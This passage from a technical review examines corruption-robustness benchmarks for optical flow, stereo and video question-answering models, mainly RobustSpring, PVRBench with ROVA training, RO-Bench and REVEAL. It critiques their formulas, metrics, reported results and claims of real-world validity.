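The eight corruptions in the first row would be just as consistent if ImageNet-C's code were run on each image separately, because their functions use no randomness. The extra work on consistency therefore changes only eight of the sixteen corruptions.

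Using the same settings also doesn't make a corruption move with the objects in the scene. For example, JPEG's grid of blocks stays in place while objects move across it. A model that matches the block edges will find no movement and no disparity. This is a fair test, since a real camera that saves each frame as a JPEG produces the same grid.

Motion blur required a new method. If $v(p)$ is the estimated movement of pixel $p$ between one frame and the next, the blurred value is

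$$y(p)=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}x\!\left(p+\frac{k}{N}\,v(p)\right)$$

The program averages $N+1$ samples along each pixel's path. If a car moves 12 pixels between frames, it gets streaks 12 pixels long, as if the shutter had stayed open until the next frame, while a motionless wall stays sharp. However, the formula uses only each pixel's own movement, so the streaks stop at the car's outline. In a real photograph, the car would also smear over the wall beside it.

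A stereo-consistent corruption can look different in the two views. Frost forms separately on each lens, so identical frost in both views would be less realistic. Motion blur also differs between views because each camera records the movement from a different position.

### Snow and rain in two cameras

The snow and rain come from a renderer first built to attack optical flow models. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) describes a program that places 3,000 snowflakes at random in a 3D scene, then adjusts them to cause the largest possible errors. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) extended the renderer to other particles, including rain, sparks and mist. RobustSpring uses the particles but doesn't adjust them to cause errors.

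Each particle has a position in the scene and a path along which it moves. For every frame, the program uses the camera's position to work out how far the particle is to the side of the left camera ($X$) and in front of it ($Z$). The usual geometry for two parallel cameras then gives its horizontal position in each view, measured from the centre of the picture:

$$x_L=f_x\frac{X}{Z},\qquad x_R=f_x\frac{X-B}{Z}$$

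The difference is $f_xB/Z$, the correct disparity for an object at distance $Z$. With the cameras in the example above, a flake 2 m away shifts by 32.5 pixels between the views. If it falls 3 cm before the next frame, it moves 15 pixels down the picture. A flake 20 m away shifts by 3.25 pixels between the views, and the same fall moves it down 1.5 pixels. When the camera turns, the flakes move across the picture along with the scene. The depth map shows whether an object hides a flake.

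Oei and colleagues made several changes to the renderer. They extended the particle paths from two frames to longer sequences, added the second camera, and took the surrounding light into account when colouring the particles. They also changed how a particle combines with the background. The older program added the particle's brightness to the picture, so rain could never make anything darker. The new one mixes the two:

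$$y=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p$$

Here $x$ is the background, $p$ is the particle's colour and $\alpha$ is its opacity. A half-transparent grey drop with a value of 0.6 in front of a bright sky at 0.9 gives 0.75, so the drop darkens the sky, as a real one can. Where particles overlap, the result does not depend on the order in which the program draws them.

### Measuring the change in a prediction

RobustSpring's main score compares a model's prediction for the corrupted images with its own prediction for the clean ones. For optical flow, it is the average distance between the two:

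$$R^c=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\left\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\right\|$$

$I$ and $I^c$ are the clean and corrupted inputs, $f_i$ is the predicted movement at pixel $i$, and $\Omega$ is the set of pixels. If a model predicts a movement of 10 pixels to the right on the clean frames, and 13 to the right and 4 down on the corrupted ones, the change at that pixel is 5 pixels. A score of 0 means the corruption did not change the prediction.

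The idea comes from the *Lipschitz constant* of a function, the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) used it to motivate a measure of robustness to adversarial changes. Oei and colleagues begin with the ratio for a single pair of inputs,

$$L^c=\frac{\|f(I)-f(I^c)\|}{\|I-I^c\|}$$

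and then drop the denominator. They argue that they have already matched the strengths of the corruptions with SSIM, so all the corrupted images differ from the clean ones by a similar amount.

That argument doesn't hold for differences in pixel values, which the denominator measures. The brightness corruption adds 0.39 to every value before clipping, while the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115. SEA-RAFT's predictions change by 0.21 pixels under brightness and 1.49 under Gaussian noise, a ratio of about 7. Dividing these changes by the corresponding changes in pixel values raises the ratio to about 24. Dropping the denominator doesn't affect comparisons between models under one corruption, because it is the same for all of them, but it does change how much each corruption counts in the average.

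Researchers need to submit predictions for only 0.05% of the pixels. This reduces the upload for a scene flow model to 1.2 gigabytes and hardly changes the scores.

### Should stability count as robustness?

As with ImageNet-P's flip probability, a model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score of 0. Oei and colleagues say this is intentional. They want to measure stability and accuracy separately, because a single error rate on corrupted images mixes the two. They therefore attached RobustSpring to Spring's existing accuracy benchmark, so researchers can report both for the same scenes.

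Used together, the two numbers are quite informative. If a corruption leaves the true movement unchanged, and both averages cover the same pixels, the error on corrupted images must satisfy

$$|E_{\text{clean}}-R^c|\ \le\ E_{\text{corrupted}}\ \le\ E_{\text{clean}}+R^c$$

SEA-RAFT has an error of 0.36 pixels on clean frames, and defocus blur changes its predictions by 0.20 pixels, so its error on blurred frames is at most 0.56. The same blur changes the predictions of SPyNet, an older network, by only 0.57 pixels, but SPyNet's clean error is 4.16. Its error on blurred frames is therefore at least 3.59, so its stability is of little use to a robot that has to avoid obstacles.

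Falling snow raises a harder problem because the flakes move. Optical flow normally means the movement of the visible surface, so where a flake covers a wall, the correct answer is arguably the flake's movement. A perfectly accurate model would then get a poor stability score. Oei and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that some corruptions, such as elastic distortion or semi-transparent rain, have no agreed true answer, and that comparing predictions with each other avoids having to choose one.

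RobustSpring also tests how much of the score comes from the particles themselves. Leaving out the pixels that rain had changed, about 90% of the image, changed the score by at most 5%. Leaving out those that snow had changed, about 60%, lowered it by up to 25%. The ranking of the models stayed the same in both tests. This is strong evidence that models spread false movement into parts of the scene that are still clearly visible, which is an error under any definition of optical flow.

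The objection is stronger for frost. Frost changed the predictions of all nine optical flow models by nearly the same amount, between 7.0 and 8.4 pixels, whereas the changes under rain ranged from 8.6 to 63.7. This is probably because frost stays still on the lens, so any model that follows it will predict no movement there. Its prediction then changes by the movement of the scene behind the frost, which is the same for every model. If so, part of the frost score penalises models for correctly predicting the motion of the visible surface. Excluding the frosted pixels, as Oei and colleagues did with rain and snow, would show how large that part is.

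### Results for optical flow

The table gives results for the nine optical flow models. All figures are in pixels except those in the fourth column, and lower is better. The noise column shows the average across the four noise types.

| Model | Clean error | Average change | Share of pixels that change by more than 1 pixel | Change under noise | Change under rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 17.5% | 1.6 | 16.7 |
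| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 40.9% | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 23.4% | 5.4 | 20.0 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 21.5% | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 21.5% | 3.8 | 33.0 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 38.3% | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 20.2% | 6.8 | 42.4 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 18.8% | 1.5 | 63.7 |
| PWCNet | 2.29 | 7.25 | 31.7% | 2.9 | 40.2 |

Rain was the most harmful corruption for every model, changing predictions by 28 pixels on average. Snow followed with 14, and frost and spatter with about 8 each. Brightness and defocus blur changed most models' predictions by less than one pixel. Fog changed the predictions of seven of the nine models by 2 pixels or less, but it changed PWCNet's by 17.

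The ranking depends heavily on the measure. GMFlow is almost level with SEA-RAFT on average change but has the largest share of pixels whose estimated motion changes by more than one pixel. It makes many small errors, while FlowNet2 makes fewer but much larger ones. A program that stabilises shaky video might cope better with GMFlow's small errors than with FlowNet2's occasional large ones, but a system that measures fine movements during surgery might not.

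Accurate models also tended to be more stable. The rank correlation between clean error and average change, calculated from the published scores, is 0.78 across the nine models, but it is close to zero (−0.12) for noise. The older networks FlowNet2 and SPyNet are among the most stable under noise. MS-RAFT+ and FlowFormer are much more accurate on clean frames, but their predictions change more than twice as much under noise.

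Oei and colleagues suggest that accurate models depend on fine details, which noise damages. They find that under rain, accurate models keep the false movement close to the drops instead of spreading it over the background. Both explanations are plausible, and together they would account for the different results. They also fit earlier work that found a strong trade-off between accuracy and robustness to adversarial attacks, because those attacks used small, noise-like changes. But the results can't establish the cause, because they cover only one version each of nine models that also differ in design and training.

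The first version of the paper covered eight models, and Oei and colleagues wrote in its abstract that accurate models are "not necessarily robust". They dropped that statement from the revised abstract, for ICLR 2026. The revision also added SEA-RAFT, which has both the lowest clean error and the lowest average change. SEA-RAFT may have had an advantage, because the version tested was probably trained on scenes from the same film as the benchmark. The paper states that no model was trained on Spring data, but its list of model versions gives "Spring" for SEA-RAFT. Without SEA-RAFT, the rank correlation between clean error and average change is still 0.69.

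SEA-RAFT has the best overall score, but its predictions changed by 4.0 pixels under JPEG compression, more than those of any other model. It may therefore not be the best choice for heavily compressed video.

### Results for scene flow and stereo

The two scene flow models, M-FUSE and RAFT-3D, have almost identical optical flow errors on clean data, at 2.52 and 2.53 pixels. Across the 20 corruptions, however, M-FUSE's flow predictions changed by an average of 3.4 pixels and RAFT-3D's by 5.0. Most of the difference comes from rain and snow. Rain changed M-FUSE's predictions by 10 pixels and RAFT-3D's by 28. M-FUSE combines information from several frames, which may reduce the effect of drops that pass quickly, but other differences between the models could also contribute.

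Both models also predict disparity in the second frame. RAFT-3D's predictions were wrong by 8.1 pixels on clean frames but changed by an average of only 0.14 pixels under corruption, which is suspiciously low. RAFT-3D gets its first-frame disparities from a stereo model, GANet, whose predictions changed by 33 pixels under Gaussian noise. It is hard to see how the second-frame disparities could change by only 0.20 pixels under the same noise. M-FUSE's results have the same problem, so the published figures may not measure the full change in disparity. If they do, RAFT-3D is close to the case of a model that is stable because it ignores its input.

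For stereo, Oei and colleagues tested six trained models based on four network designs. They used two versions each of LEAStereo and GANet, one trained on a synthetic dataset and one on KITTI, a collection of real street scenes recorded from a car. The figures are again in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Clean error | Average change | Gaussian noise | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACVNet | synthetic | 1.5 | 15.8 | 39.2 | 12.9 |
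| RAFT-Stereo | synthetic | 3.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 79.4 |
| LEAStereo | synthetic | 3.9 | 21.9 | 80.9 | 22.1 |
| LEAStereo | KITTI | 6.2 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| GANet | synthetic | 4.6 | 12.1 | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| GANet | KITTI | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 11.4 |

In these results, the more accurate models tended to be less stable. The two KITTI-trained models had the largest errors on clean images, but their predictions changed least under corruption. Training data also mattered at least as much as network design. Noise changed LEAStereo's predictions by 81 pixels after training on synthetic data and by 15 pixels after training on KITTI. KITTI's real photographs contain some sensor noise, which may explain part of the improvement.

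Training on KITTI made some models less stable under certain corruptions. Under frosted glass blur, 70% of LEAStereo's predictions changed by more than one pixel after training on KITTI, compared with 12% after synthetic training. Oei and colleagues describe RAFT-Stereo as more resilient than the others across most groups of corruption. It has the smallest overall share of predictions that change by more than one pixel (33.4%), but by that measure it leads only on colour changes and noise, and other models do better on blur, image quality and weather. Measured by the average distance predictions move, only the synthetic version of LEAStereo is less stable than RAFT-Stereo, because RAFT-Stereo's errors in rain and snow are so large.

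### Large movements and a single strength

Some of the very large changes are due as much to the film as to the models. Objects in Spring can move by up to 1,700 pixels between frames, and its largest movements are 1.5 to 3 times those in KITTI and Sintel, another dataset from an animated film. When a model loses track of something that moves 1,000 pixels, its prediction can change by that much, and a few such cases can dominate an average. The same model's predictions might change much less in slower video, so a score of 17 pixels in rain is useful for comparing models on Spring but does not predict the error in a real storm.

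RobustSpring also tests each corruption at only one strength, so readers can't tell from the results whether a model gets worse gradually or fails suddenly as rain gets heavier, or whether two models would rank in the opposite order in lighter rain. Running RAFT on the full set already took 20 hours on one professional graphics card, so testing five strengths would take about 100.

RobustSpring also has no incoherent version of its snow or rain for comparison, so it can't show how much the coherence itself matters.

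### The check against real photographs

Oei and colleagues claim that RobustSpring scores indicate robustness in the real world. As evidence, they estimated the sensor noise in 200 street scenes from KITTI and selected the noisiest 20. These scenes have no clean versions, so they could not measure how much the noise changed each prediction. Instead, they took the difference between a model's error on the noisy scenes and its error on the others. They divided this by the model's error on clean data and compared the result with the equivalent ratio from RobustSpring.

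Models that were relatively robust on RobustSpring were generally robust on KITTI, and vice versa. The comparison covered at most the nine optical flow models. The only clear exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than on RobustSpring. Oei and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised KITTI scenes during training. They describe the agreement between the datasets as qualitative and give no correlation coefficient.

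MS-RAFT+ may have the same advantage as FlowFormer. The version in the study was also trained partly on KITTI 2015, and the noisy images come from that dataset's training set.

The 20 scenes are also a narrow sample. Ten are numbered consecutively, from 60 to 69, which suggests that several come from the same drive. Their estimated noise ranges from 2.4 to 3.5, presumably in brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, while RobustSpring's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 29. Noise this mild may affect a model's error less than differences between streets do. Methods that estimate noise from a single picture can also mistake fine texture, such as leaves, for noise.

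Dividing by the clean error also favors inaccurate models. On RobustSpring, noise changes SEA-RAFT's predictions by 1.6 pixels and SPyNet's by 2.2. After division by their clean errors, the scores are 4.6 for SEA-RAFT and 0.5 for SPyNet, so SPyNet appears far more robust even though noise changes its predictions more. A model with large clean errors on both datasets will tend to get a low ratio on both, which could produce some of the agreement by itself.

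The check is therefore weak evidence even for noise. It also can't support the benchmark's main innovation, consistency in time, depth and stereo, because the four noise corruptions are the ones that lack it. Testing that innovation would require stereo video of real rain, snow or frost, preferably with footage of the same street in clear weather.

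## Perturbed video for models that answer questions: PVRBench

Many recent video models take a clip and a written question and reply in words, often explaining how they reached the answer. Researchers can score these models by ordinary accuracy, which is simpler than comparing predicted movements pixel by pixel. Preserving labels is harder, though, because one clip may come with many questions, and added fog can hide the answer to one without affecting the rest.

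*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduced PVRBench (Perturbed Video Reasoning Benchmark), which tests video reasoning models on corrupted video, and ROVA, a method for training models to handle the corruptions.

### Drone flights, rooms and 12 effects

The clips come from two existing benchmarks. UrbanVideo-Bench, by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, tests models' recall, perception, reasoning and navigation with 1,547 clips of flights over cities, some filmed by real drones and some rendered in two simulators. VSI-Bench has 288 videos of rooms such as kitchens and offices, and about half of its questions concern sizes or distances.

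He and colleagues report more than 9,000 videos and 51,000 questions, but their two sources together have only 1,835 clips. They don't explain the difference. The total would fit five versions of each clip (9,175 videos), one clean and one for each of the four groups of effects. If this guess is right, the benchmark covers 1,835 scenes, and five versions of the same flight provide much less evidence than five different flights. The "27 scene categories" also seem to be types of question, 16 from one source and 11 from the other.

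The table lists the 12 effects, along with those in the documentation for the training code that He and colleagues released.

| Group | Effects in PVRBench | Effects in the released code |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | dusk, night, overexposure, shadow | the same four |
| Camera motion | translation, zoom, rotation | the same three, combined as camera shake |
| Occlusion | static, dynamic | random blocks |
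| Weather | fog, rain, snow | light rain, heavy rain, storm, snow, hail |

He and colleagues generate the corruptions in advance and keep them fixed for each video, so every model gets the same test. They write that they use depth to place blocking objects and match the weather to the scene. Their example of suitable weather is rain on a windscreen in driving scenes, although the two sources contain drone flights and indoor scenes. They don't say what happens to the indoor clips in the weather group, where an effect such as snow would be unrealistic.

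### The mask equation

The paper describes the corruption of a frame $f_t$ with two multiplications:

$$P_t=B_t\odot C_t,\qquad f'_t=f_t\odot P_t$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. $B_t$ is 1 where the effect applies and 0 where the frame should stay clean. $C_t$ gives the strength of the effect at each pixel, from 0 to 1.

The program cannot be using the formula as printed. A clean pixel has $B_t=0$, so the formula turns it black. A corrupted pixel with a value of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and at the full strength of 1 it doesn't change. No pixel can become brighter, so the formula can't produce overexposure or fog, which raises a dark pixel towards the brightness of the fog. It can't produce camera motion either, because multiplying a pixel's value doesn't move anything. At best, the formula could produce darkness, shadows and black obstacles.

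Mixing each pixel with the colour of the fog, flake or obstacle would produce most of the effects that don't move the picture. RobustSpring makes its snow and rain this way.

The code's documentation suggests that the real program does more than multiply, since it lists overexposure, moving particles and camera shake. But it does not fully match the paper, because it includes no fog and its occlusion settings control the size and share of random blocks, with no mention of depth. The code is for training, so He and colleagues may have made the benchmark's fixed corruptions with a different program. So far, the paper's description is the only evidence that depth guides the corruptions.

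### Shuffled frames and widely spaced frames

In training, He and colleagues also put the frames of each video in a random order. If $\pi$ is the random order, the corrupted video is

$$V'=\left\{f_{\pi(t)}\odot P_t\right\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

Shuffling reorders the frames but not the masks, so snow would drift smoothly across a scene that jumps about at random. This may be useful for training, and He and colleagues found that it brought a small gain, but it breaks temporal coherence. It also doesn't preserve labels, because nobody can tell from shuffled frames what a drone did after it turned left.

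The 12 effects in the benchmark do not include shuffling, and He and colleagues describe the test videos as coherent. However, their section on building the benchmark refers to this same equation. Presumably they apply only the masks, because shuffling the test videos would make many questions about routes and the order of events unanswerable.

Even without shuffling, temporal coherence may hardly matter in this benchmark. The UrbanVideo-Bench clips last 87 seconds on average, and most of the models receive 32 frames, or one every 2.7 seconds if the frames are evenly spaced. A snowflake falling at 1 metre per second drops 2.7 metres in that time, so a nearby flake has usually left the picture before the next frame. Snow that follows correct paths would therefore look almost the same in these frames as snow redrawn at random. Coherence could still matter for effects that last longer, such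 as darkness, fog or a fixed obstacle.

PVRBench has no incoherent version that would test this.

### Results as relative drops

He and colleagues report the share of clean accuracy that each model loses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with public weights, has an accuracy of 0.51 on clean video and 0.33 on perturbed video, so it loses 35% of its clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted, average | Relative drop | Lighting | Occlusion | Camera motion | Weather |
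|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 11% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.51 | 14% | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.44 | 17% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.57 | 0.45 | 21% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Embodied-R 7B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 22% | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 | 0.33 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

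(The project page for *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* gives 0.50 for GPT-4o on corrupted videos and 0.61 for Gemini-3-Pro on clean ones.)

Occlusion was the hardest group for every model in the study. The other three groups differed by only a few points, which may reflect how strong He and colleagues made each effect as much as the nature of the effects.

A relative drop understates the damage if a model can get some answers right by guessing. If every question had four options, guessing would score 0.25. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's margin over chance would then fall from 0.26 on clean videos to 0.08 on corrupted ones, a loss of 69%. GPT-4o's margin would fall by 24%. The paper doesn't report the actual chance score, which depends on PVRBench's mix of question types.

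### Can the questions still be answered?

He and colleagues write that their corruptions keep the questions answerable, but they report no test with people. Whether a question stays answerable depends on both the corruption and the question. Dusk rarely changes the answer to "How many chairs are in the room?", but an obstacle can hide one of the chairs. Some UrbanVideo-Bench questions ask whether the destination is visible, and thick fog could change the correct answer from yes to no. The benchmark would then mark an accurate model wrong.

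Simulated camera motion is a particular problem because many of the questions are about movement and distance. If a program gradually enlarges the picture, the drone appears to fly forwards. The original answer still describes the real flight, but the video now contains false evidence about it.

The best evidence that the questions remain answerable after corruption is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, after ROVA training, scored 0.56 on corrupted videos and 0.59 on clean ones. The corrupted videos therefore still contained enough information for the model to answer most of the questions it could answer from clean ones, unless it had learned to answer some without the video. The average doesn't rule out a minority of impossible questions, especially under occlusion.

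During training, ROVA has the model judge whether a corrupted clip contains enough information for a reliable answer. ROVA set aside 11.8% of the samples as too hard in the first 50 steps, but only 3.5% in the last 50. The judgement depends on the model's current ability as well as on the video, so it can't replace a human check on answerability.

He and colleagues also trained with three strengths of corruption. Accuracy on their validation set was 40.2% at a strength of 0.5, 39.1% at 0.7 and 36.8% at 0.9. They write that higher strengths make samples unanswerable, but the lower accuracy alone doesn't show that. They chose 0.7 as the best balance, even though 0.5 scored higher.

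### Scores for written reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so PVRBench also has five scores for the written reasoning: fragility, consistency, belief, recovery and attention. GPT-4o rates the text for coherence, awareness of the corruption and use of evidence. Each score runs from 0 to 5, and higher is better except for fragility, which He and colleagues leave out of the average.

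On this average, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 3.41 on clean videos to 2.55 on corrupted ones, GPT-4o from 3.82 to 3.39, and Gemini-3-Pro from 3.91 to 3.52. The scores largely follow accuracy.

The scores are hard to interpret. The paper refers to a prompt for the judge's instructions, but that prompt compares two pieces of reasoning and returns a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it cannot produce five separate scores out of 5. It also gives the judge only text, so the judge could not check whether a landmark mentioned in the reasoning appears in the video. GPT-4o rates its own reasoning as well as that of the other models, and He and colleagues report no human ratings for comparison.

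One showcase answer illustrates the difficulty. The question asks how a drone should land, given the direction of blowing sand. The model infers a wind from the west because the sand moves from left to right. This is true only if the camera faces north, although the answer reads well. The question is also unusual for a corruption test because it has no answer for the clean video, which contains no sand.

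### Training with ROVA

ROVA trains a model on pairs of clean and corrupted videos. The model writes several answers for each version, and the program adds up the rewards for each pair of answers:

$$R=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{correct}}+0.3\,r_{\text{reasoning}}+0.7\,r_{\text{answer}}$$

The first reward is 1 if the model follows the required format and 0 if not, and the second is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last two measure how well the model's responses to the clean and corrupted versions agree. GPT-4o scores the similarity of the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1 and the match between final answers as 0 or 1. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The program skips clips that are already easy for the model and saves very hard ones for later.

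The highest possible reward is 3, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to the clean and perturbed videos, for the same reasons, still gets 2. Recognising this problem, He and colleagues tried rewarding agreement only when the answer to the clean video was correct. When it was wrong, they used a correct answer as the target instead. Accuracy on PVRBench was slightly lower with this change, at 0.46 instead of 0.47.

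ROVA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on corrupted videos from 0.33 to 0.47, and its clean accuracy from 0.51 to 0.53. It raised Embodied-R's accuracy on corrupted videos from 0.42 to 0.50, a relative gain of 19%. The abstract's claim of a relative gain of "at least 24%" therefore does not hold for every model it names.

Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a table comparing the resources used for training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 33.0% with ordinary training on clean videos, 36.8% with clean and corrupted pairs, and 39.1% when the program also selected the clips. Another table in the paper gives 45%, 48% and 53% for what appear to be the same three methods. The methods rank in the same order in both tables, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

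ROVA also trains on the same four groups of effects that PVRBench tests. Its 72B version scored 0.56, just above the 0.55 of Gemini-3-Pro, which was not trained this way. ROVA's higher reasoning scores have a similar weakness, because GPT-4o's judgements are used as a reward in training and GPT-4o also scores the test. This may not matter much, because the average reasoning score only fell from 2.99 to 2.97 when He and colleagues used the public model Qwen3-13B as the training judge instead.

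### The held-out test

He and colleagues ran a better test of ROVA by training Qwen3-VL-13B on two groups of effects and testing it on the other two. The table shows accuracy in percent, with an asterisk for groups absent from training. The first row comes from the main results. The second is for a model trained with random masks of a fixed shape.

| Training masks | Clean | Lighting | Occlusion | Camera motion | Weather |
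|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 43 | 35 | 39 | 42 |
| Random, fixed shape | 52.1 | 47.1 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Weather and occlusion | 56.5 | 53.6* | 50.4 | 52.9* | 54.2 |
| Weather and camera motion | 56.7 | 52.8* | 52.5* | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| Occlusion and lighting | 55.9 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 52.5* | 53.2* |

Accuracy was almost as high on the groups left out of training as on those included. This is the paper's strongest evidence that ROVA teaches models more than how to handle four particular effects.

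However, some of the benefit isn't robustness. The three models beat the one trained with random masks by 5.8 to 9.3 points on the absent groups, but also by 3.8 to 4.6 points on clean videos. A general improvement in answering questions could therefore account for between half and four fifths of each model's lead on the absent groups.

Oddly, the model that had not trained on occlusion did better on it, at 52.5%, than the two that had. The paper gives no margins of error, so this may be chance. It could also mean that the details of the effects matter less than having two versions of each video to compare. All four groups come from the same research team's software, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would carry over to real fog or to another team's simulated fog. PVRBench has no footage of real bad weather to check against.

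### Corruption by generative editing

Rain overlaid on a video leaves the road dry. A generative video editor redraws a clip to match a written instruction. It can wet the road, dim the sky and add reflections all at once, because it has learned from videos in which these things occur together. It needs no depth map and can make changes that would be difficult to program, but it may also redraw things that should have stayed the same.

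*RO-Bench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses editors of this kind to change the style, objects or background of videos. A language model rewrites a clip's caption, and an editor then produces a video to match it. People remove poor results, and GPT-4o writes the questions. The benchmark has about 2,100 videos with captions and 8,600 multiple-choice questions.

The average accuracy of eight models fell from 70.3% on the original videos to 52.7% on the edited ones. Accuracy fell most on questions about actions, by 24.0 points, compared with 11.5 for questions about whether an object is present. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to disrupted visual cues about movement. The editor may have caused some of this disruption. If it blurs the hands of someone pouring tea, for example, the action may be unclear to people as well. The paper does not report human accuracy.

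The labels are also less certain than in a conventional corruption benchmark, because the correct answer to several types of question comes from the caption. If the caption changes from "dog" to "fox" but the editor draws something that still looks like a dog, a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong. Manual filtering should catch obvious cases, but the paper gives no error rate. GPT-4o also writes a question for each video, so the drop may partly reflect harder questions.

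Yang and colleagues then trained a model, LLaVA-Next, on 1,328 edited videos and their 332 originals. Its accuracy on edited test videos rose from 43.4% to 74.2%. The "21.73% performance increase" in the abstract is the reduction in the accuracy gap between original and edited videos, from 26.6 points to 4.8. A version trained only on unedited videos still had a gap of 30.9 points, so the edited videos clearly helped narrow it. But the training and test videos came from the same editing process, so the model may have learned to handle the flaws that process introduces.

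Editing can also change the correct answer on purpose. *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test of 600 pairs, each with one question and two videos, one real and one edited to show something that defies expectations. The two videos require different answers, so a model that relies on what usually happens will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. These edits are not corruptions, because a corruption should not change the answer, but here the changed content is part of the test instead of a hidden source of error.

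### Stress tests with known answers

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) chose control over realism in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. Their benchmark, REVEAL, has five tests that a model fails if it relies on a shortcut. They tested both people and 12 models. On the tests with two or six possible answers, people scored between 78% and 100%, while most models scored below chance.

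One test is a form of occlusion. The program divides each frame into 128 vertical strips and makes four copies, each showing only 24 strips on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so six copies are enough to show the frame's whole width. People can still recognise the action almost as well as before, but model accuracy stayed between 0% and 12% as Sethuraman and colleagues varied the number and direction of the strips.

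These videos are obviously artificial, but the human results show that they still contain the answer. PVRBench's occlusion results cannot show this for its own videos. People do have one advantage, because the eye blends pictures shown in quick succession, while a model that samples only some of the frames may never receive all the strips.

Another test measures whether models can tell apart the camera movements that PVRBench uses as corruptions: panning left or right, tilting up or down, and zooming in or out. Half of the models did no better than guessing. A model that cannot identify a zoom may also fail to account for one when it judges how far a drone has flown.

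REVEAL also addresses whether a model fails to detect something or detects it but reasons badly, a question that He and colleagues raise but cannot settle with accuracy and written reasoning. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at six stages. If a classifier can read the correct information from an early stage but not a late one, the model detected it but later lost it. If no stage contains the information, better reasoning cannot help. The same method could show whether fog in a video hides a building from the model or only leads the model to a wrong conclusion.

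REVEAL's simplest control would be easy to add to PVRBench. Sethuraman and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the video with black frames, and models still answered from the wording. Without that control, it is unclear how much of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 0.33 on corrupted videos comes from the video and how much from the questions.

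## Do synthetic scores predict performance in real conditions?

People usually want a corruption benchmark to tell them how well a model will work in real fog, snow or darkness. The *proxy validity* of a score is the degree to which it predicts this. A score could support three different predictions:

- *Ranking:* the model with the better score will also do better in real conditions.
- *Size of the loss:* a model that loses 20 points in synthetic fog will lose about 20 points in real fog.
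- *Transfer of fixes:* a training method that raises the score will also raise accuracy in real conditions.

Synthetic scores can rank models correctly without predicting their accuracy in real conditions or whether improvements will carry over. Suppose three models classify 70%, 60% and 50% of pictures correctly in synthetic fog, and 45%, 40% and 35% in real fog. The ranking is the same and the correlation is 1, but the synthetic scores are 15 to 25 points too high. Extra training on synthetic fog might then raise the best model's synthetic score from 70% to 85% by teaching it to ignore the cloud pattern the program generates, while its accuracy in real fog stays at 45%.

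### Effective robustness

A model that is accurate on clean pictures usually does well on difficult ones too, so two robustness scores can rise together simply because both follow clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, introduced a measure that removes this influence. They took 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that gives the expected accuracy on a shifted test set for each level of clean accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

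$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the clean test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues fit the curve as a straight line after converting each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

In their example, model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose the fitted line lowers every logit by 0.5. Model A's clean accuracy has a logit of 1.39, which drops to 0.89, giving an expected accuracy of 70.8%. Its actual accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. The same calculation gives model B an expected accuracy of 84.5%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points.

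Model B still gets slightly more of the shifted pictures right, so it is the better choice for someone who has to use one of them. Effective robustness answers a researcher's question, which is whether a method adds anything beyond accuracy. A method can even raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a method turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

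$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method should score above zero on both.

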